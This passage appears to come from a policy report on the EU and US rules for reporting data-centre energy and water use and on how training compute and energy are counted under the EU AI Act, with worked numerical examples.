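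Growth rates have the same problem. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Commission's total for 2025 as 20.7 TWh and reports that electricity use rose by 26% and water use by 52% in 2024. All these figures are based on incomplete data. If more sites report each year, the total rises even if no data centre uses more electricity. The Commission also publishes the number of reporting sites, which helps a little, but a new site could be a 600 kW server room or a 100 MW campus.

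Some of the entries were also wrong. EY and its partners checked four measures against plausible ranges and judged the data from 77% of the sites reliable. One measure was full-load hours, the time a site would need to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Many entries implied fewer than 50 hours or more than 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

The study's averages show the same problem. Average IT power was 17,075 kW and average IT energy was 15,457 MWh, which implies that the equipment ran at full power for only about 900 hours, or a tenth of the year. The medians imply nearly 4,200 hours, which is far more believable. A few operators probably entered their power in the wrong unit. Entering watts instead of kilowatts, for example, would make a site look a thousand times too large.

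Some odd values are correct. A site that opened late in the year, for example, may report a very high PUE because it ran its cooling with hardly any servers installed. But an automatic check on the form, or a telephone call to the operator, could resolve most of these problems. They are a reason to distrust the first year's totals, but they do little to justify ending collection, because operators and officials are unlikely to find such errors until someone has to fill in the form.

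### Secrecy and the Aarhus complaint

National authorities can see the figures for each site on their territory, and the Commission can see them all. Article 5 of the 2024 regulation requires both to keep these site figures confidential. The public gets the number of reporting sites, total IT power, total energy and water use, and average ratios, for each country and for the EU.

The Commission may break the averages down by type or size of data centre only for categories with at least three sites. As written, this minimum does not apply to national totals. In the first round, Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting site, so publishing any of their totals would disclose one company's electricity consumption.

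The secrecy fits poorly with the directive, which requires member states to make operators themselves publish information about their data centres. The directive exempts trade secrets protected by EU or national law, and it provides for a public database of aggregated figures. The Commission concluded from these two provisions that it had to keep all figures for individual sites in the database confidential. That turns an exemption for particular secrets into a general rule, so a site's water consumption is treated as commercially sensitive without anyone having to explain why.

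Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* traces the clause to industry pressure. In a position paper on the draft, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called for measures to prevent disclosure of confidential business information. It also wanted the authorities to erase the reported data within two years, which the final text does not require. The Commission denied copying the clause from lobbyists, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

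In late September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention. This treaty, which the EU joined in 2005, gives the public a right to environmental information. According to Stanciuc, the newsroom accuses the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around the industry and of making the little data it releases hard to read. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

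Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach the convention, which supports Lighthouse Reports' legal argument. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament have since called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to drop it. After the Commission cited commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou filed a new, narrower request for site figures without names. Leaving out names might protect confidentiality in Germany, which has 335 sites, but an unnamed site in Malta could still be identified because the country has far fewer.

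Operators say that publication would harm their commercial interests. This argument is strongest for a site with one large customer, because the site's electricity use would show roughly how much computing that customer runs. It is weaker for a building with dozens of tenants, because their combined consumption reveals little about any of them. The present rule protects both kinds of site equally. Letting operators apply for secrecy site by site would account for the difference.

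According to the Irish Examiner's sources, the Commission's internal reason for keeping operators' figures confidential is that operators might stop reporting if the figures became public. Reporting is a legal duty, so this worry makes sense only if operators can ignore the duty without much risk. Participation has not been good even with confidentiality. It might have been lower still with publication, but the record suggests that enforcement would do more for the database than confidentiality has.

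### The rating scheme

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted rules for rating individual data centres above 500 kW. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine the rules before they could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels should appear in 2027, and the Commission plans to review the scheme by the end of 2028.

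The labels will grade sites from A to G on measures such as energy efficiency and water use. An earlier draft, summarised by the law firm Philip Lee, would have the database generate labels automatically by 15 August 2027, but only for sites that had reported their data. Once customers start asking for labels, this could give operators an incentive to report, which the 2024 regulation lacks.

The energy grade depends on PUE. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) put sites with a PUE of up to 1.15 in class A, up to 1.25 in class B and up to 1.35 in class C. The Commission revised the draft in July, so the final limits may differ. Under the March limits, the data centre that trained GPT-3, with a PUE of 1.10, would get an A, and the average German site would get a C.

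PUE does not measure how much energy a site uses overall, or how efficient its servers are. Suppose a site uses 100,000 MWh for its servers and 15,000 MWh for everything else, so its PUE is 1.15. The operator then installs better servers that do the same work with 80,000 MWh, while the overhead stays the same. The site now uses 20,000 MWh less, but its PUE rises to 1.19 and it drops from class A to class B.

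Lighthouse Reports makes a related complaint that the labels leave out total consumption and other figures needed to work out a site's carbon footprint. It says the choice of ratios "has no basis in technical constraints". That seems correct, since the database can't calculate the PUE unless the operator reports total energy.

Peters (2026) raises a different objection on behalf of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. Geography does affect the grades, because cooling takes more energy in a warm climate. The industry's own voluntary pact allows for this by setting a PUE target of 1.4 in warmer places and 1.3 elsewhere. The Commission says the scheme is meant to help people compare sites within the same region, which would avoid much of the problem, but a customer choosing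 between Finland and Spain will probably compare the grades anyway.

### Minimum standards

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, which data centres would have to meet in addition to reporting their performance. A public consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study began in early 2026 and lasts 24 months, so the proposal is due well before the study ends.

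DIGITALEUROPE (2026) calls such standards premature and potentially harmful, and wants a phased approach that builds on evidence. The objection has some force, because only a third of sites are in the database and a quarter of those reports are unreliable. But it is an objection to standards, and it makes reporting more urgent, because the evidence DIGITALEUROPE wants to wait for has to come from operators, including its own members.

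The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up construction. Companies may therefore design many of the new sites before any minimum standard applies.

### How the United States estimates its total

American researchers have had to work out national consumption from the outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, of about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. In June 2026 Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the laboratory's model. It builds the total up from equipment:

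1. Estimate how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year, with data from market-research firms.
2. Estimate how many chips go into each AI server and how long servers stay in use, which gives the number now running.
3. Estimate each type of server's average power draw from its rated power, its draw when idle and how busy it is.
4. Add storage, network equipment, cooling and other overhead.

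A simplified example shows how much the total depends on the third step. Suppose the country has a million AI servers, and each draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at full load. If they run at 50% load on average, each draws about 6 kW, and together they use 53 TWh a year. With 20% overhead, the total is 63 TWh. If they run at only 40% load, the total falls to 55 TWh. Companies know how busy their servers are, but outsiders have to assume a value.

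Smith and colleagues asked equipment manufacturers and data-centre owners to comment on their assumptions. They also ran several scenarios and calculated what they call compounded uncertainty, the range from combining the most extreme values of every assumption. This presents the doubt frankly, but the range is probably too wide for a forecast, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

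The American model covers the whole country, including companies that would never answer a questionnaire, but its total is an estimate. The EU database contains mostly metered figures, but only for a minority of sites. A national model is also of limited use to grid planners, because shipment data show how many servers companies bought but not where they installed them.

### The proposed federal survey

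The EIA's proposal of 27 November 2026 would replace some of these assumptions with reports from the sites themselves. Data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment would receive Form EIA-872 every year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The EIA expects about 1,400 filers to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form, at a cost of about $1.16 million. That comes to just under nine hours and $830 per site, a trivial expense for a data centre of this size.

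The EIA would ask about energy consumption and related site features, though the notice doesn't list the questions. A data centre could be a separate building, a clearly defined area within a building, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The agency would publish only aggregate figures, as the EU does. It is accepting comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the first survey later that year, covering 2026.

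The notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. Earlier in the year, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to approach. The Department of Energy (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had urged a mandatory survey, that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of approval the EIA had used.

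Europe's experience suggests that a legal duty alone would not guarantee a full set of answers, and a voluntary form would presumably get fewer answers. The EIA might still produce a better total than the Commission did. A statistical agency can adjust for missing answers if it knows which sites exist and roughly how large they are, and the Commission had no such list.

Other American bodies are collecting data through electricity suppliers. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed an act on 1 December 2026 directing the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of those suppliers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. Grid planners could use such a register without waiting for data-centre operators to report.

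### The Barragán and Beyer bill

The EIA would collect data for statistics. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a bill in June 2026 that would instead hold large AI sites publicly accountable for their environmental effects. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares the bill with a 2024 Senate bill.

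| | 2024 Senate bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that choose to | Operators of AI sites, or connected groups of sites, above 50 MW |
| Where the reports go | A voluntary system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), every year |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | A fine, once a report is six months late |
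| Time for an EPA study of AI's impacts | Two years | One year |

The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. It would ask an operator to correct the problem before imposing a fine, and would base the fine on the size of the site and the length of the delay. The bill sets no amounts for the fines and authorises no additional money for the EPA's work.

The bill's 50 MW threshold is a hundred times the European one. A 50 MW site would use 438,000 MWh if it ran at full power all year, about 340 times the energy used to train GPT-3. The bill would therefore cover the campuses where companies train the largest models, but miss many of the sites that process users' requests. It would apply to sites with AI equipment, but operators would report the whole site's impacts rather than AI's share.

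Barragán sits on one of the two House committees that have the bill, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. The bill would not override state laws, such as the seven on data centres that California enacted in September 2026, some of which require disclosure.

The two versions also treat unsettled measurement methods differently. In 2024 the sponsors wanted NIST to develop a voluntary reporting system and to leave any reporting requirement for later. The 2026 bill has NIST bring together industry, local governments and Native American tribes to develop measurement standards, but it also requires annual reports.

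## How training compute is counted

A developer can count training compute from its chips or from its model. The hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The parameter-based count uses the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. With good records, either count is simple arithmetic. Deciding which computing to include is harder, because developers now do much of their computing outside the main training run.

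The AI Act prescribes no method for counting training compute, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe both counts and set rules on what to include. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study from the pool of outside experts who advised the Commission, addresses the same questions in more detail and sometimes reaches different answers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published it.

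The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. No formal standard exists to replace them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is:

**training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation**

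If the number of chips changes during the training run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the developer takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

The developer can find the number of chips and the hours in its own logs, and the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The data sheet lists several peak speeds because chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Halving the length from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers has to use the higher peak.

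Utilisation is harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Broken chips have little effect, and failures every three hours during Meta's Llama 3 training lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

Outsiders have to guess utilisation, which a developer can measure during the run. Two of the worked examples in the guidelines start from published chip-hours and assume 50% utilisation. The GPT-3 run achieved about 20%, so that assumption would have given about two and a half times the true compute.

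### Counting from the model

For a standard language model, the parameter-based formula is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that it reads. The 6 is the number of operations that each parameter requires for each token:

- **Two in the forward pass**, when the model reads the text and predicts what comes next. It multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum.
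- **Four in the backward pass**, which works out how to improve the prediction. One multiplication and addition traces the error back through the model's layers, and another calculates how much the parameter contributed to it.

The count of training tokens includes repeats. One model in the guidelines was trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens of data, so its developer would count 10 trillion tokens.

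The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, entering the full trillion would make the result ten times too high, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

The formula also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more computation as texts get longer. This omission has made little difference so far. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on some texts of 131,000 tokens, but these made up only about 5% of the training. For that model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

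Other designs require different calculations. If a developer freezes some parameters while training the rest, the frozen ones need about four operations per token instead of six. Some image models apply the same parameters to every part of a picture, so their compute depends on the picture's size. In such cases the developer can count the operations in one full pass, often with software, and multiply by the number of passes.

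Erben and colleagues also suggest replacing the 6 with about 0.16 for experimental models with one-bit parameters. Developers shouldn't use that figure because it doesn't count operations. It comes from dividing 6 by the energy that such models save.

### One run counted both ways

A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has a parameter-based count of 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

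The developer uses chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% utilisation, so each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run takes 1.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.17 million chip-hours, which is 2,000 chips running for 87 days. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak speed and the utilisation gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP again.

A clerk who has the right chip-hours can still get the wrong answer:

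| Calculation | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The clerk assumes a lower utilisation | 10¹⁵ | 30% | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| The clerk looks up the 8-bit peak by mistake | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The clerk's choice of utilisation rate makes the reported compute a quarter too low. Using the wrong line on the chip's data sheet doubles the reported figure and puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

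The two methods are not fully independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens a chip processes per second. In the invented run, each chip processes about 667 tokens per second and each token takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its peak. The figure for operations per token comes from the parameter-based formula, so a developer that calculates utilisation this way will get the same total from both methods.

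Developers can estimate training compute from the chips' running time and utilisation, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The two estimates can differ if utilisation comes from a meter that records everything the chips do. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the metered total would be a third higher. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their count.

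Erben and colleagues compared both counts for 23 models with enough published information. On average the counts differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. They recommend that developers calculate both and report an average, but their main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the counts' product) and their annex the harmonic mean, which is lower. The difference between the two means is usually trivial, but it can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If one count were 7.2 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.44 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be above the threshold at 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean below it at 9.6 × 10²⁴.

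The Commission lets developers choose either method, or another one. This seems better than averaging the two results for the reported total, because a developer that has measured its utilisation carefully gains nothing by mixing in a rougher number. The second count is more useful as a check on the first.

### The permitted error

The European Commission allows the same 30% margin of error for every estimation method. Developers judge whether their own estimates fall within that margin, and must document their assumptions and the uncertainty these create.

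The 30% margin applies to the reported figure, not the true one, so a report less than 30% too low can still leave the true figure outside the margin. The clerk who assumed 30% utilisation reported 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is 25% below the true figure of 6 × 10²⁴. The margin on that report is 1.35 × 10²⁴, so it extends only to 5.85 × 10²⁴, just short of the true figure.

A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ and conclude that it need not notify anyone. The guidelines advise only close monitoring of compute when an estimate is below the threshold but its margin of error extends above it. This problem does not arise for estimates below about 7.7 × 10²⁴, since even a 30% error would leave actual compute under 10²⁵.

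Erben and colleagues would also exempt developers from tracking operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator requested details. Many steps are far smaller than that. When the research institute AllenAI adjusted Llama 3.1 405B to human preferences, one stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training.

The guidelines contain no such exemption, and leaving out the full 20% would leave almost no room for other mistakes within their 30% margin. A developer that did so would report 80% of the true total, and adding 30% to that gives 104%.

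### What belongs in the total

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10²³ FLOP guide for general-purpose models, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The wider definition follows Recital 111 of the AI Act, which names pre-training (the large run that builds a model's general abilities), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

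Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test for cumulative compute. A developer would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

| Type of compute | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it | Count, including the model's attempts |
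| Generating synthetic data | Count if the data are not public | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Leave out |
| Running the teacher | Not named, but the general rule appears to cover it | Count if its output is specific to the student |
| Merging models | Count the training of all of them | Count any shared base once and add the rest |
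| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Count the training of all of them | Count only the largest |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Leave out |

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to train on the result. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

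Erben and colleagues count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning because these depend on the model's current ability and would be of little use for training a different one. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but attempts that the developer keeps private fit their rule on private synthetic data, which also covers discarded data.

Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, rather than six, because it requires only the forward pass. Suppose the invented model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on 1 trillion of them. Generation takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²³, which brings the model's total from 6 × 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²⁴.

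Counting only pre-training compute is no longer a safe approximation of the total. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against cumulative thresholds, partly because fine-tuning took little compute compared with pre-training. This was a fair description of the models they knew; Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, estimate that one common kind of fine-tuning added only about 1% to the compute for Llama 3 405B. But they also cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model after pre-training, and they admit that they would not have predicted this a year earlier.

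Many developers also train a separate reward model to score the attempts. The European Commission lets them leave out the compute used to train this model, but the exemption does not mention the compute used to run it. That compute should probably count, because the scores directly shape what the main model learns.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data are training examples generated by another model or by an earlier version of the same one. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate them unless they are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

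The source of the training data can therefore greatly change the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion to train another model of the same size. Generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²³, so the developer counts 2.6 × 10²⁴. A competitor that downloaded the same trillion tokens from a public website would count only the 6 × 10²³, although the resulting models could be identical.

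Erben and colleagues wanted to avoid this difference by leaving out the compute used to generate any data that other models could reuse. They point out that text written by people adds no compute to the count, and that an auditor often cannot tell which data are synthetic or which model produced them. Their rule is easier to apply, but they acknowledge that it conflicts with Recital 111. The recital explicitly lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it.

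The Commission's version also has awkward results. A developer can lower its count by publishing its data. A developer that buys private data from another company has to include computing that it did not do and may know nothing about, and can at best estimate the amount and explain its method.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Developers don't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. But the compute used to generate the teacher outputs that the student imitates appears to count under the general rule.

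The teacher's forward passes can take more compute than the student's own training. Suppose the invented model learns from a dense teacher with 500 billion parameters, which processes all 10 trillion tokens. The teacher's forward passes take 10²⁵ FLOP and the student's training takes 6 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. A developer could easily read the exemption as covering everything the teacher does and report only 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission should state which reading it intends.

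### Merged models and failed runs

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total includes the compute used to train every model in the merger. Erben and colleagues agree, but specify that a base model shared by several of the merged models counts once. The guidelines do not mention shared bases, though counting one twice would include operations that nobody performed.

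The disagreement is larger when a developer combines several existing models into a new mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues count only the part that used the most compute, because they doubt that combining models creates abilities none of the parts had. If four models each needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined model has 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the guidelines and crosses the threshold, but only 3 × 10²⁴ under the study's rule.

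Erben and colleagues admit that their rule would let a company hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule is safer as a first filter. If it overstates a model's importance, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. But the Commission may never look at a model whose importance a rule understates.

Neither text counts failed experiments. The Commission reasons that they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. It also exempts model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but training a model to behave more safely still counts. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting such training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities.

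These exemptions exclude most of a developer's compute. By the estimate cited earlier, final training runs used only 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2024. The exemptions are reasonable for a threshold meant to reflect what one model can do, but they make the reported number a poor guide to the total resources behind the model.

### Changes after release

When a developer updates its own model, the European Commission considers it the same model, however large the update, unless the developer starts a new pre-training run. The Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have counted some larger updates as new models. Under the final version, the developer adds the compute from each update to one running total. If the invented model has reached 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with reinforcement learning, three later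 updates of 10²⁴ FLOP each would take it over the threshold. A developer might contest this, because Recital 111 refers only to activities before deployment.

When another company modifies a model, the limit is one-third of the compute used to train the original, so for a hypothetical model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP it would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit.

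If the company making the change does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. For the invented model, this fallback is one-sixtieth of the normal limit. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create extra paperwork for its customers.

Compute from two companies can add up to more than 10²⁵ even when neither has used that much alone. If one company used 6 × 10²⁴ to train a model and another used 5 × 10²⁴ to modify it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company would have to notify the Commission because its modification took more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ and the modification 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be the same, but the modification would be less than a third of the original, so neither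 company would have to notify anyone under the one-third rule of thumb.

### When a developer can know

The two-week deadline for notification depends on when a developer can be said to know that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six stages:

| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it could use, and a rough model size |
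| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | The design, and roughly how many parameters and how much data |
| Running small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Which design and settings work |
| Committing resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips it has set aside |
| Starting training | Day 0 | The actual speed and utilisation |
| Finishing training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The final total |

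Under one proposal, developers would give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. Before then, plans may still change, and owning enough chips for a large run does not mean a developer will carry one out. Later notice would come after the developer has started spending most of the money, which is too late for a rule meant to work in advance. When it commits the resources, the developer can already supply all the inputs for a hardware-based estimate: the number of chips, their expected utilisation and the planned training time.

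The timings are rough. Companies publish little about how they plan training, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They also give three different figures for the same stage: days to two weeks before training, one to three weeks, and three to four weeks.

The choice between those figures affects whether the Commission gets any warning before training starts. A developer that commits its resources three days before training can notify the Commission as late as the eleventh day of the run and still meet the two-week deadline. If it commits them three weeks before, it must give notice at least a week before the run begins.

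A single stage is also too late for the largest models. Suppose a developer is designing a model that it expects to need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even the lowest plausible total, 3 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, so the developer knows a month or more before training that it will cross it. The European Commission's test of whether a developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold works better in such cases, but the guidelines only tell developers to make their estimate before pre-training starts.

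The Commission can learn little about risk from an early notice, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest further reports when training ends and when the model is final. They expect their preferred stage to become harder to identify as some companies move towards continuous training that has no clear beginning or end. In that case, a developer would notify the Commission when it commits to a programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

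A decision made after pre-training can also start the two-week notification period. With its planned reinforcement learning, the hypothetical model would reach 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer would not have to give notice before the run. If the developer later decided to use another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the expected total would rise to 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the two weeks would begin with that decision.

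## How training energy is measured or estimated

A developer can meter its electricity use directly, whereas it has to calculate its FLOP. The reading depends on where the meter sits, because cooling, networks and idle machines use power that a sensor on a chip doesn't register. A developer without suitable meters can multiply its chip-hours by the power each chip draws and by the building's overhead. With good records, that estimate should come within about a third of the metered amount. Much larger gaps arise when people disagree about which runs and machines to include.

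### Where to put the meter

Electricity enters a site, passes through battery systems and distribution units to the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and then reaches the chips. A meter can measure it at any of these points.

| Position | What the meter records | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The AI chips alone, through built-in sensors | Misses the server's other processors, memory and fans |
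| Server | Everything inside the server | Misses cooling, power losses and network equipment elsewhere in the building |
| Rack, or the battery system behind several racks | Servers and the network equipment beside them | Misses cooling; mixes in other customers' machines if they share the racks |
| Whole site | Everything, including cooling | Mixes in all other work in the building |

The energy reading from the chips is the easiest to get, but it is far below the total used in training. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) cites the records of BLOOM, a language model that researchers trained in France. Active computing on the chips accounted for only 54.5% of the electricity, idle servers for 32% and shared infrastructure for 13.5%.

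A site meter records all the energy a site uses, but it gives the energy of one model only if the building does no other work during the run. Ebert and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend measuring at what they call the cumulative server level. The developer adds up the readings from every server in the run, or uses rack or battery-system meters if these cover exactly the machines it used. It then reports the site's PUE alongside the total.

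Separating the servers' energy use from the building's overhead shows whether a change in energy use comes from the model or from the building. Suppose a training run uses 4,170 MWh at the servers. The site total would be about 4,600 MWh in a building with a PUE of 1.1 and 6,600 MWh in one with the world average of 1.58. Judged by the site total alone, the model would appear to use 44% more energy in the second building, although its servers did the same work with the same electricity.

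PUE is only a rough correction, because operators normally calculate it for a whole site over a year, and that figure may not fit one hall of AI chips in summer. The EU's public database doesn't give the PUE of individual sites, so a developer that rents its computers there has to ask the operator.

Many data centres already have the necessary meters. Ebert and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which 66% of respondents could track power at least by rack, and about a third could track it by server. But 11% of the European respondents expected to need more than four years to install adequate metering. Ebert and colleagues assume that the sites that train large models are among the better equipped, since electricity is a major cost there. That seems likely, though the survey did not cover those sites separately.

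Small companies that rent a few servers for fine-tuning have less access to energy readings. German law already requires data centres to tell their customers each year how much energy those customers used, and Ebert and colleagues want a similar duty across the EU.

### The estimation formula

Without meter readings, the usual estimate is:

**training energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × PUE**

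An energy estimate has to include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, which some researchers list separately. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) reports experiments on a supercomputer in Barcelona. It multiplies 2,020 chip-hours by 0.6 kW per chip, adds 30% for the rest of the server and applies a PUE of 1.08, which gives 1.7 MWh.

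The hypothetical run from the previous section took 4.17 million chip-hours. At 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 5,000 MWh. It would use roughly four times the energy of the GPT-3 run for 19 times the compute, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. The rate for converting FLOP into MWh therefore depends on the hardware.

The figure of 1 kW per chip comes from measurements. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with published benchmark data for servers with eight H100 chips and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. In the most demanding runs, training large language models used an average of 7.7 to 7.8 kW per server, or just under 1 kW per chip. A stress test reached only 8.4 kW.

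The next table varies one input at a time for the invented run and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Range | Resulting energy |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, which determines the chip-hours | 60% down to 20% | 3,300 to 10,000 MWh |
| Power per chip | 0.74 kW (a very short fine-tuning job) to 1.28 kW (the server's full rating) | 3,700 to 6,400 MWh |
| PUE | 1.05 to 1.58 | 4,400 to 6,600 MWh |

Utilisation matters most to outsiders, who have to guess it. The table somewhat exaggerates its effect, because chips draw less power when they aren't computing. They still draw a lot, though. One Brookhaven server whose chips were busy only 36% of the time used 4.6 kW, compared with 1.8 kW when fully idle.

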